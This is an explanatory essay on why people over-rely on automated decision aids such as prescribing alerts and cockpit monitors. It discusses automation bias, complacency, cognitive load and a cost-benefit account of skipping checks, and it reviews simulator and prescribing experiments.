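# Why people over-trust automated decision aids: mental load, time pressure and the difficulty of checking

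## What over-trust in a decision aid is and how it is measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person advice, alerts or a diagnosis but leaves the decision to them. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drugs, image-analysis software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and cockpit displays show pilots which engine is failing. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) acknowledge in their systematic review, *Automation bias*, that most research on such aids in medicine finds that they improve performance overall. But no aid is always right, and people sometimes accept wrong advice when they could have found the error. This behaviour is called over-reliance. Over-trust is an attitude, and is one possible reason for over-reliance.

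Suppose a hospital doctor admits a patient who is allergic to penicillin. She enters the patient's medicines into a prescribing system, which checks each order and shows an alert when it detects a danger. One of the medicines is amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, but no alert appears. Another is metformin, a diabetes drug, and an alert wrongly warns that the patient's kidneys are too weak for it. The doctor could discover both errors, because a drug reference and the patient's record are a click away.

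If she prescribes the amoxicillin because nothing flagged it, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. If she strikes the metformin off the list because of the alert, she makes a commission error, which means acting on the aid's wrong advice. The names are a little awkward here because the omission error ends with a drug prescribed and the commission error with a drug withheld. The distinction is whether the mistake follows from a missing alert or a false one.

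The patient is invented, but the pattern of faults comes from a real experiment. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients each. Every patient's list included one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. When the aid was meant to be wrong, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one.

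Both kinds of error are signs of automation bias. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka, whose definition Lyell and colleagues adopt, called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use an aid's output as a mental short cut instead of finding and weighing information themselves. Goddard and colleagues define it more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Their definition covers only the outcome, while Mosier and Skitka's also includes a cause. An experimenter who counts wrong prescriptions has observed only the outcome.

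Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should, so that its failures can go unnoticed. The doctor becomes complacent if, after months of correct alerts, she stops opening the drug reference. She is complacent even on days when every alert is correct and no patient is harmed, so complacency shows up in records of checking sooner than in records of errors. It is not obvious, however, how often one should check an aid that is nearly always right. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

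### Trust and reliance

The word "trust" has at least two meanings in this literature. Lee and See's much-cited 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that can follow. Lee and See link the two with a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. Other writers use "trust" for the intention itself, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. A later conference paper, *Trust Us*, reconciles the two usages by proposing that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. For example, a doctor could think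 equally well of the system in two cases but look up only the drug that might kill the patient.

Most experiments measure reliance, not trust, because reliance is easier to record. A simulated prescribing system, for example, logs which drugs people ordered and which alerts they overrode, and the experimenter knows which of those decisions were wrong. Trust is an attitude, so experimenters have to ask people about it, and the answers may not match what people do.

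Inferring the attitude from the behaviour is risky, because different attitudes can lead to the same behaviour. Imagine three doctors who all strike off the metformin. One believes the system hardly ever errs. Another thinks it is mediocre but has six patients waiting. The third doubts the alert, but doubts her own knowledge of kidneys more. Only the first clearly over-trusts the aid. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the things other than trust that influence reliance. They also mention time and effort, but in their example these reduce reliance, because operators who trust an automatic system may lack the time to switch it on. With an alert, the quick option is usually to comply, so a shortage of time should increase reliance.

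If people under pressure accept wrong advice without trusting the aid more, lowering their trust in it will not do much to prevent this.

Lee and See define over-trust more exactly, as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. They call trust well calibrated when it matches those capabilities, and add that it can be more or less specific to a function. Our doctor might be right to trust the system on drug interactions but wrong to trust it on allergies, and a single rating of her overall trust would not show the difference. By this definition, people can also over-rely on an aid without over-trusting it. Someone who correctly believes an aid is right 99 times in 100 will still make an error if she accepts its advice in the one case it gets wrong.

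### Why an unaided control is needed

Suppose a decision aid wrongly recommends amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, and most doctors in a study prescribe it. Some of them would have made the same mistake without the aid, through carelessness or because they did not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Errors made with a wrong aid therefore count as automation bias only to the extent that they exceed the errors people make unaided.

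The correction can be large. In the prescribing experiment, the students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios when the aid failed to flag it, but also in 49.1% of scenarios when they had no aid. The bias is the difference, 28.7 percentage points. By this measure, well over half of the misses with the faulty aid would have happened anyway.

Comparing a faulty aid with a working one measures something different from comparing it with no aid. When the alerts were correct, the students let the dangerous drug through in only 8.3% of scenarios, almost 70 percentage points lower than with the faulty aid. Most of that difference comes from losing help that an unaided doctor never had, so it is much better evidence of the value of correct alerts than of whether people do less of their own checking when an aid is present.

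The subtraction works only if the unaided condition matches the aided one in everything else. Lyell and colleagues gave every student all nine combinations of aid and task, so the same people supplied both figures, and allocated the patients to the combinations at random. The drug reference was available throughout. The students were told that no system was checking for errors in the unaided scenarios and were advised to use the reference. They were also told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. The students therefore knew that the aid might be wrong and could find out when it was. Otherwise, it would be hard to call accepting bad advice over-reliance.

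People without the aid must also perform well enough that a faulty aid could make them worse. If the unaided students had missed every dangerous drug, the experiment would have shown no omission bias, however little the aided students checked.

An unaided control group provides an error rate for the group, but it doesn't show whether a particular doctor who prescribed the amoxicillin would have caught the error alone. Records of verification, meaning the checking of an aid's output against independent information, get somewhat closer to the individual case. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examined how such checking related to errors with and without alerts. If the doctor never opened the drug reference, she did not check. If she did open it, we still can't be sure she used what it said, because some people in earlier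 experiments consulted everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong and followed it anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and a count of clicks would wrongly classify such a person as a careful checker.

### Tasks, time, load and the check itself

People who attribute over-reliance to an "overloaded" user may mean any of four things. Multitasking means having other tasks that compete for attention with supervising the aid. Time pressure is a deadline, or a penalty for taking longer, that leaves less time than a full check needs. Cognitive load, in its first sense, is the demand that work places on a person's limited working memory. Verification complexity is the number of steps a check requires to acquire, transform and interpret information. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) treats verification complexity as a feature of the system, and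 time constraints and cognitive load as features of the context in which someone uses it.

In a hospital the four tend to rise together on a bad night. They can still vary separately, as small changes to the doctor's work on the same patient show:

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking | She works out the dose of a third drug in her head and has no other job | The system fills in that dose, and she watches another patient's heart monitor instead |
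| Time pressure | She may take as long as she likes | She must finish the order within a minute |
| Cognitive load, as demand | The system fills in the dose of the third drug | She works out that dose in her head |
| Verification complexity | The kidney result stands beside the alert, with the safe limit for metformin | She must find a blood result, calculate kidney function from it and look up the limit |

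The multitasking comparison needs the odd trade between dose and monitor because a second job normally adds to the total demand. Unless the first job becomes lighter by about the same amount, the experimenter changes both the number of jobs and the demand at once.

Task complexity, the amount of information in the whole task, is a separate factor. Lyell and colleagues varied it by giving some patients three drugs and six pieces of relevant information, and others eight drugs and seventeen pieces. A longer list doesn't necessarily make the metformin alert harder to check, since the doctor still compares one kidney result with one limit. But when the amoxicillin alert is missing, nothing on the screen points to that drug, so she can find the danger only by going through the whole list. Eight drugs take more checks than three, even if each check is equally easy. Task complexity might therefore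 affect omission errors but not commission errors.

Cognitive load can also mean the effort a person actually spends, and this meaning causes more trouble than the others. With a decision aid, effort can easily differ from the demands of the task, because a person can accept the advice without doing the work the task requires. In the version where the doctor has to calculate kidney function, she works hard if she does the calculation but hardly at all if she strikes off the metformin at once, though the task is the same. A doctor who over-relied on the aid would therefore report a lower load when asked afterwards how much mental effort she spent.

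Low effort ratings among people who make errors therefore don't prove that easy work causes errors, since the effort may be low because they didn't check the aid. High ratings are also ambiguous, because a doctor may report high effort after either a demanding job or careful checking. To show that load makes people over-rely on an aid, an experimenter has to raise the demand deliberately and see whether errors increase.

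Experiments do not always separate cognitive demand, verification complexity and multitasking. In a monitoring study by Bailey and Scerbo, described by Lyell and colleagues, people with the simpler task watched gauges with the danger zones marked. People with the more complex task read raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement. Bailey and Scerbo defined this as a difference in cognitive demand, and people monitored less well when the demand was higher. But recalling the limit and comparing the number with it is also part of the check, so verification complexity increased too, and either factor could explain the result. The interruptions in the prescribing experiment also combine factors. While a student was reading drug information, a dose calculation appeared that required keeping three facts in mind, and the student had to answer it before going on.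 This added a task and a demand on memory, but the student did the two tasks one after the other, so it was multitasking only in a weak sense.

### Is a second task necessary?

The older view in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, is that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Lyell and colleagues describe this as the prevailing opinion. The reasoning is that attention is limited, so people with other work to do withdraw attention from whatever the automation seems to be handling.

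But much of the support for this view concerns complacency. Two of the works that Lyell and colleagues cite for it, from 1992 and 1993, are studies of people monitoring automation for failures, and in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey likewise link competing manual tasks to complacency. Limited attention explains an omission error well enough, but it is less obvious how it explains a commission error, in which the doctor has to respond to a false alert on the screen.

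In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera argued that difficulty in checking an aid's output can be enough to cause automation bias, even when a person has only one task. Some single-task experiments had found the bias and others had not. The number of tasks cannot explain that difference, so they suggested that it depends on how complicated the output is to verify. Multitasking still matters on this view, because the complexity of checking appears to add up across simultaneous tasks.

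The older view holds that the bias requires multitasking, while the later view holds that a hard check is enough to cause it. A single experiment in which people with one task over-rely would refute the older view in its strict form, and the prescribing experiment is such a case, since the bias appeared even without interruptions. That result does not establish the later view, because the false alerts gave direct access to the drug reference. The check therefore took few steps to begin, and the students may have accepted the alerts for some other reason.

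Another possibility, proposed by Hondrich and Ruschemeier, is that the system, the user and the context work like links in a chain, with the weakest one limiting how well a person can verify. Making a check easy would then do little for a doctor who has no time, and a doctor who cannot follow the check would gain little even from unlimited time. If so, whether multitasking or verification complexity matters more depends on which link is weakest in a given workplace. To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter has to vary the difficulty of the check and the number of tasks separately, and compare each version with people who have no aid.

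## Why people skip a check that costs effort or time

Researchers have three explanations for why a doctor might miss an aid's error that she could have caught: she was attending to something else, the check required her to hold too much in mind at once, or she thought it wasn't worth the trouble. All three predict that a busy doctor will miss more of these errors than an idle one, but their predictions differ for a doctor who has nothing else to do and faces a check with many steps.

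### Attention that moves away from the aid

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, offers one model for complacency and automation bias, in which people shift their attention away from the aid. Hondrich and Ruschemeier summarise the kinds of factor that contribute to this shift: the system's reliability and how much of the work it does; the load and responsibility the situation places on the person; and the person's attitudes, self-confidence, tiredness and motivation.

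The model is a loop, and the doctor with the false metformin alert can illustrate it:

1. The system has been reliable and the doctor thinks well of technology, so she tends to pay less attention to whatever this system handles. Parasuraman and Manzey call this tendency "complacency potential".
2. Her situation determines how far the tendency affects what she does. On a quiet shift she may still open the patient's record, but when other patients are waiting her attention goes to them.
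3. She takes in too little information about the alert. She either leaves the blood result unopened or glances at it without working out what it means.
4. She therefore lacks an accurate picture of the patient's kidneys.
5. If the alert is right, nothing bad happens. If it is wrong, she withholds a drug that the patient needs.
6. The outcome changes the tendency she started with. An uneventful outcome strengthens it, and a failure that she notices weakens it.

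If an aid is right 95 times in 100, a doctor who accepts its advice without checking gets 19 correct answers for every wrong one, and she may never hear about the wrong one. She therefore gets used to skipping the check and is rarely corrected.

People can learn this way without any decision aid. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy about accident investigations, describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site while trains were running, and nothing had happened. They assumed they could safely do the same after lunch.

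Parasuraman and Manzey's model explains well why over-reliance grows with experience of a reliable aid. It is less useful for comparing causes, because it identifies which factors matter but not how much each one does. Parasuraman and Manzey also do not single out the difficulty of the check. Adding it to the model would still not show whether a hard check matters more than a second task.

### Checks that exceed working memory

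Cognitive load theory began in education, to explain why some lessons are harder to learn from than others. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, date its first full description to a 1988 article by Sweller. Its basic premise is that working memory can process only a few elements of new information at a time. Someone who has already organised the same information in long-term memory can retrieve it as a single element, which is why a fluent reader sees a word where a beginner sees a row of letters.

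Mental load depends on how many elements a person has to consider together, not on how many the task contains. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, call this element interactivity. The symbols of the periodic table are hard to learn because there are so many, but a person can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 involves much less material, but a beginner has to relate all the symbols in the three lines of the solution to one another, and Chen and colleagues count 15 symbols.

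A doctor's checks differ in the same way. Searching a list of eight drugs for a penicillin takes time but little mental effort, because she can consider one name at a time. Checking those eight drugs for dangerous combinations is tedious because there are 28 pairs, but she still considers only two names at a time. The metformin check can take more mental effort than either, because she may have to combine a blood result with the patient's age and sex in one formula, then compare the answer with the limit for the drug.

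Cognitive load theorists distinguish the intrinsic part of that load, which comes from the calculation itself, from the extraneous part, which comes from how the information is presented. If the blood result and the limit are on different screens, for example, the doctor has to remember one number while she looks for the other, though writing it down would help. A better display would remove the extraneous load, but she would still have to do the calculation unless the system did it for her.

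Verification complexity counts the steps in a check, but cognitive load theory implies that some steps demand more mental effort than others. Six look-ups that a doctor can finish one after another may strain her working memory less than two steps that each depend on several values. A researcher who only counts steps could therefore misjudge which check is harder.

An overloaded doctor who is willing to check an alert may still follow it when it is wrong. She may give up halfway through the check and rely on the alert, or she may finish with the wrong answer and conclude that the alert was right. A second task makes this more likely if she has to keep its details in mind while she checks, but an intricate check could overload her on its own.

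Knowledge should reduce overload. A kidney specialist knows the limit for metformin and can recognise a worrying blood result at once, while a student has to reach the same judgement step by step. Experiments on students might therefore exaggerate how often experienced doctors are overloaded. But Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so overload is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

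There are also reasons to be cautious about applying cognitive load theory to decision aids. It was built to explain learning, and a doctor who reads an alert is trying to make a decision, not to learn. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many early experiments did not directly compare cognitive loads. Researchers used the theory to design a teaching method and, if students learned more, took this as support for the theory. There is also no settled way to measure a task's complexity. Chen and colleagues cite a review by Liu and Li that found 24 definitions, only two of which took account of what the person already knew.

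### Checks that cost more than they seem worth

People may also skip a check they are able to do because they decide that the benefit doesn't justify the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test this cost-benefit account of over-reliance on AI. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) take from that work the prediction that people rely on an AI system less when checking its recommendation takes less mental effort than solving the task alone. Gemma Innes-Jones described an earlier version of the idea in a 2012 conference paper quoted by Aerossurance, in which an operator weighs the lower workload of less monitoring against the risk that the automation will fail.

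A small calculation makes the reasoning explicit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from any study. A person checks when

(1 − r) × d × L > s × k

Here r is the aid's reliability, the probability that its advice is right, so 1 − r is the probability that it is wrong. If there is an error, d is the probability that a check finds it and L is the loss if it goes through. The product (1 − r)dL is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent. On the other side, s is the number of steps in the check and k is the value of the attention that each step uses. Competing tasks and deadlines both raise k, because attention is worth more when the person has something else to do with it.

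Take an aid that is right 95% of the time, a check that finds 90% of errors, and a loss of 100. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5. Whether the person checks then depends on the cost:

| Check | Situation | Cost (s × k) | Gain | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Nothing else to do (k = 1) | 2 | 4.5 | Checks |
| Two steps | Competing tasks or a deadline (k = 3) | 6 | 4.5 | Skips |
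| Six steps | Nothing else to do (k = 1) | 6 | 4.5 | Skips |
| Six steps | Competing tasks or a deadline (k = 3) | 18 | 4.5 | Skips |

The second and third rows matter most for the dispute about multitasking. A busy person skips an easy check for the same reason that an idle person skips a laborious one, because both checks take the same effort (6). On this account, either multitasking or a hard check can cause over-reliance without the other.

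The formula multiplies steps by the value of attention, so raising one increases the effect of the other. Going from two steps to six adds 4 to the result for someone with nothing else to do, but 12 for someone under pressure. In an experiment that varied both, extra steps should therefore put people off more when they are busy. This difference might not appear if nearly everyone already skips the shorter check, as in the second row, because checking can't fall much further.

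Whether a check is worth making also depends on the gain, which falls as the aid becomes more accurate and rises with the loss from an error. If the aid were right 98% of the time, the gain would fall to 1.8, and even a person with nothing else to do would not find the two-step check worth making. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the gain would rise to 45, and the person would make all four checks in the table.

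Checking for a missing alert takes more effort than checking a false one, because the doctor has to go through the whole list. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the aid has missed a danger in a list of eight drugs, and each drug takes two steps to check. The gain from checking is still 4.5, but the effort of searching, on the same scale, is 16 even for a doctor with nothing else to do, so she skips it.

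### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a person with a single task. If people over-rely on an aid only because other work takes their attention away, making the check harder should have little effect on this person. Cognitive load theory predicts that she will have trouble if the check has many interacting parts. If people skip checks to save effort or time, she should skip any check with enough steps, even if each step is trivial.

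Raising the stakes would help show whether people skip a check because it isn't worth the effort or because their working memory is overloaded. If it isn't worth the effort, they should make the check when the possible loss is larger. If they are overloaded, they may try harder and still fail, so higher stakes would lead to more attempts at checking but not many more errors caught.

Records of behaviour can also help show why people fail to check an automated aid. If the effort or time involved puts them off, they should mostly leave the information they need unopened. If they are overloaded, more of them should open it and then give up or misread it. Inattention could produce either pattern, so inattention is harder to test for with a log of clicks alone.

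Hondrich and Ruschemeier proposed that the weakest of the system, user and context factors limits checking. This also conflicts with the formula for the burden of checking, in which a strength in one place can make up for a weakness in another. If a designer cuts a two-step check to one step, the burden on a busy person falls from 6 to 3, and she does the check. If context were the limiting factor, the simpler check would hardly help her. An experimenter could test this by giving people a one-step check under heavy time pressure.

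How well the formula applies may depend on the kind of time pressure. It applies well when time spent checking carries a penalty, because the person can always accept the penalty and check. It may not apply to a strict deadline, since a doctor with 20 seconds left cannot complete a check that takes 40, however much is at stake. Shortening the check helps only if the doctor can then finish it in the time left.

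The explanations can also be combined. Competing tasks can raise k, the value of attention, while overload can lower d, the probability that a check finds the error. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach. It models a driver who divides attention between the road and a task inside the car as well as limited mental resources allow. In this model, glances away from the road result from weighing the two tasks within those limits and are not a separate cause.

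This flexibility is a weakness as well as a strength, because some value of k would fit any behaviour. A researcher who sees someone skip a check and concludes that k must have been high has therefore explained nothing. To test the formula, researchers must deliberately change the effort that attention takes, the number of steps or the size of the loss, and predict the result in advance.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

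It is sensible to skip a check that costs more than it is worth, even though this will sometimes lead to an error. Suppose the doctor in the third row of the table handles 1,000 alerts. About 50 will be wrong, and if she never checks, they will cost 5,000. If she checks every alert, she will catch about 45 of the 50. The remaining five will cost 500 and the checks 6,000, so she will be worse off. An experimenter who counted only errors would record 50 cases of over-reliance if she never checked, even though that was the better choice.

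Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove an operator was complacent, because even someone who monitors as well as possible will be looking elsewhere some of the time. To show complacency, one has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that she looked less often. Without that evidence, they warned, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

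Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate such a standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation in which people had several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. They applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this did not fit the view that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

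One result from their model seems to contradict the formula, in which a more reliable aid is less worth checking. In the model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. Both may hold because looking at a gauge takes very little effort. If the effort of a check is 0.5 in the formula, the check is worth making at a reliability of 60% and also at 98%. Reliability changes the decision only when a check takes enough effort to outweigh the gain. Looking up a patient's kidney function is much closer to that kind of check than glancing at a gauge is.

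People may not usually get the balance right, though. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compared people's performance with decision aids against a calculated optimum and found it highly inefficient. In one experiment, with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable, people came closer to the optimum with the less reliable aids. The experiments tested how people combine an aid's judgement with their own, not whether they skip checks. People can also fall short of the optimum by using a good aid too little, so the result is not in itself evidence of over-reliance.

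Skipping a check is unjustified when the check would have been worth the effort or time and the person could have known this. Overestimating the aid can lead people to make this mistake. Suppose the prescribing system is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time about kidneys. The gain from checking a kidney alert is then 27, which justifies even the six-step check on a busy shift. A doctor who relies on the overall figure will skip it. Innes-Jones distinguishes failing to perceive a risk from perceiving and accepting it, and this doctor has failed to perceive it.

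It also matters who bears the loss, because the doctor does the checking but the patient suffers if the drug is wrong. If she gives the patient's loss only 30% of its full weight, the gain from checking falls from 4.5 to 1.35, and she skips a two-step check that the patient would want her to make. Her choice may still be reasonable given poor working conditions. If a hospital gives her too many patients, each check takes attention that other patients need, and telling her to be more careful doesn't change that.

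Occasional checks can also reveal how reliable the aid is now, which is a reason to make them even when a single check isn't worth the effort or time. If a software update reduced the aid's reliability from 95% to 80%, the gain from checking would rise from 4.5 to 18, and the six-step check would become worthwhile for someone with nothing else to do. Someone who never checks may not find out about the decline. The formula includes only the error that a check might catch today, so it understates the value of checking whenever the aid might change.

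### Habits, shared responsibility and failed checks

After hundreds of correct alerts, a doctor may not consider checking at all, whereas the explanation based on effort and time assumes that people make a fresh decision about each alert. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, published in 2000, shows that learning can produce this sort of behaviour without any weighing of effort or time. The paper simulates people working with automation using a network of simple units that learns from experience. The network reproduced the main experimental findings on complacency.

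If a new display puts the kidney result beside the alert, a doctor who decides each time whether checking is worth the time and effort should start checking straight away, but one who skips the check out of habit may not notice that it has become easy. An hour-long experiment might therefore overestimate how quickly a better display would change the behaviour of people who have used the old one for years.

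Other people, and the aid itself, can also make someone feel less responsible. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite research in which people saw a decision aid as a powerful agent with better analytical abilities than their own. They argue that this can diffuse responsibility, as when members of a group each make less effort because others share the work. A doctor might assume that the system, or the pharmacist who sees the order next, will catch any mistake. This could be represented as a smaller L, but the remedy would be different, because making the check easier would not change the doctor's view of whose job it is.

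The formula also treats d, the chance that a check finds an error, as fixed, although the same pressure that leaves less attention for checking can lower it. If a hurried doctor finds only 30% of errors instead of 90%, the gain from checking drops from 4.5 to 1.5. She then has less reason to check, and is more likely to miss the error if she does. Telling her to check every alert might lead to more checks without preventing many errors.

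The wish to save effort explains over-trust least well when people check the aid and still accept its error. Some people find information that contradicts the aid and dismiss it, and others look at the information without taking it in. Both groups have already made the effort to check, so the wish to save effort can explain at most why they did not think harder about what they found.

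## Simulator experiments with one task and with several

The view that people over-rely on automation only when they have another task to do rests largely on experiments in which people flew a simplified aeroplane on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two of these with 40 people, in 30-minute sessions. In the first, each person had three jobs: keeping the aircraft on course by hand, managing its fuel, and backing up an automatic routine that watched the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the person then had to notice the abnormal gauge unprompted. Someone who didn't notice made an omission error.

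For some people, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. People noticed 33% of the malfunctions that the steady routine missed, compared with 82% for the changeable one. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people noticed nearly every failure, whether or not the routine's reliability was steady.

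Being busy with three tasks was not enough to cause poor monitoring. Both groups in the first experiment were equally busy, and one of them still caught 82% of the failures. Monitoring was poor only when people had three tasks and the routine's reliability stayed the same.

The routine also failed far more often than real cockpit equipment does, so the pilots were regularly reminded that it could fail. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had it fail only once in a session. Most people who only watched the engine gauges caught the failure, compared with about half of those who also had to fly. Those who also flew were more likely to catch the failure if it happened in the first ten minutes of the half hour than in the last ten, while those who only watched the gauges did equally well in both.

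A third group, which had a much simpler monitoring task, also did worse towards the end. This counts against the idea that attention fails only when other work draws it away, since this group had the least to do. They may have been bored. Attention to a dull display fades with or without automation, so their misses are weak evidence of over-reliance.

People may also have missed failures in the original experiment because the engine gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the tasks they did by hand. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. People with a steady routine still monitored them poorly, so the position of the display was not the main problem.

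In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey drew on this research to link complacency to competing manual tasks. They added that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Why an easy check cannot settle the question

A person checked the routine by looking at a gauge to see whether the reading was normal. Few checks could be easier, and this greatly affects what the single-task result can show.

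Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges detected close to 100% of failures. All three explanations of over-reliance predict this result, because these participants had no other task competing for their attention, had little to hold in working memory, and could check a gauge with a glance. The result fits the view that over-reliance requires multitasking, but it fits equally well the view that a hard check is enough to cause it, because nobody in the single-task condition faced a hard check. The high detection rate also left little room for a bias to appear.

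These experiments show that having other tasks to do can be enough to make people skip even an easy check, at least when the automation behaves consistently. They do not show that people skip such checks only when they have other tasks.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly by hand throughout while they monitored displays that ranged from marked gauges to raw numbers. As in the earlier work, people monitored poorly when the automation was highly reliable. They also got worse as they gained experience with it, and a single failure over three sessions was easy to miss. People did worse on the harder displays too. In Bailey's (2004) dissertation on two studies of the same design, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, monitoring complexity was among the most important influences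 on performance.

Everyone had the same flying to do, so if only competition from other tasks mattered, the kind of display should have made little difference. Bailey and Scerbo's result therefore gives the later view some support, but this support is limited because we cannot tell how much of the drop is over-reliance without an unaided error rate for each display.

More recently, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people supervise automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Everyone worked under both a low and a high workload and, as in earlier work, detected fewer failures under the high one. Reliability made little difference, whereas Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. People also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half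 times as often as its false alarms. This would be expected if people skip checks to save effort, since a missing alarm takes more effort to check for than a false one.

### A longer check with nothing else to do

A better test of the older view would give people a single task and a check that takes some work. Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone of the US Federal Aviation Administration had run something close to this a few years before the flight simulations. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), they sat 40 students in front of a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen had two flight paths with eight aircraft on each, and a small label beside every aircraft gave its altitude.

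The students had to find any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. No single label looks wrong when this happens, so they had to compare aircraft with one another. Each of the two paths had eight aircraft, which make 28 pairs, so a complete check took 56 comparisons. Students without an aid took about 20 seconds to find a pair in the first hour and about 30 seconds in the second. They also had to report an obvious fault, three Xs in place of an altitude, and their speed at this did not change over the session. Comparing aircraft was evidently harder than spotting an abnormal reading.

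Half of the students had an aid that announced matching altitudes. Over the two hours it caught 22 of 24 pairs, missing one early and one late. The aided students caught 35 of the 40 missed pairs (20 students with two each), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to rely on the aid and overlook the pairs it missed, increasingly as the session went on.

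A difference of one pair in 40 is very small, but so was the experiment. Treating the 40 chances as independent, which is not quite accurate, gives a 95% range from about 11 percentage points fewer misses with the aid to about 16 points more. A modest bias could therefore have gone unnoticed, though one as large as the 28.7 points in the prescribing experiment would probably have shown up.

However, the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to find the first pair that the aid missed, twice as long as the unaided students, who took 14.1 seconds. For the second missed pair, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, mostly because the unaided students had slowed down. Each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so the slower students usually still found it. With a shorter deadline, they might have missed more pairs.

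This is probably the best simulator evidence that people with one task do not over-rely on automation, because checking took real work and the students did it anyway. Thackray and Touchstone suggested this was because they had told the aided students that backing up the automation was an important part of the job, and the students seemed to take the job seriously. But two features of the task also made the students likely to keep checking.

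First, each comparison involves only two numbers. The search is long, but it never requires a person to hold many things in mind at once, so it reveals little about checks that overload working memory. Second, the students gained nothing by skipping the check. Between announcements they had little to do except compare altitudes, and they had to stay for two hours either way. A doctor whose only task is prescribing can move on to the next decision if she accepts an alert without checking it. Having only one task can therefore be very different for someone keeping watch than for someone working through a list.

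The bias affects conflict detection too. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, also used an air traffic task and found that people made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they worked without it.

### Aids that give a diagnosis

The aids in the flight simulations mostly failed by giving no alert. An aid that names a cause or recommends an action can also give wrong information, and people who act on it can then make commission errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied these errors with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When part of the system failed, an alarm sounded, and the operator had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

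In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on diagnosing the faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault, and for some of these students it also listed the repair steps or carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

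Operators could click on an instrument reading to see it for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues had worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could tell how complete each check was. Moray and Inagaki asked for this kind of standard.

While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, the checks were thorough but became less complete as they got harder:

| What the operator had to do to confirm the diagnosis | Average share of it that operators did |
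|---|---|
| Open two readings | 97.6% |
| Open three or four readings | 93.1% |
| Open two readings and make two test adjustments to the system | 91.1% |

The decline is statistically reliable and in the direction that verification complexity predicts, but it is small, at 6.5 percentage points from the easiest check to the hardest. On the hardest checks, operators whose aid carried out the repairs did less than the others, usually opening the readings but leaving out the adjustments. Operators in every group also gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than carelessness.

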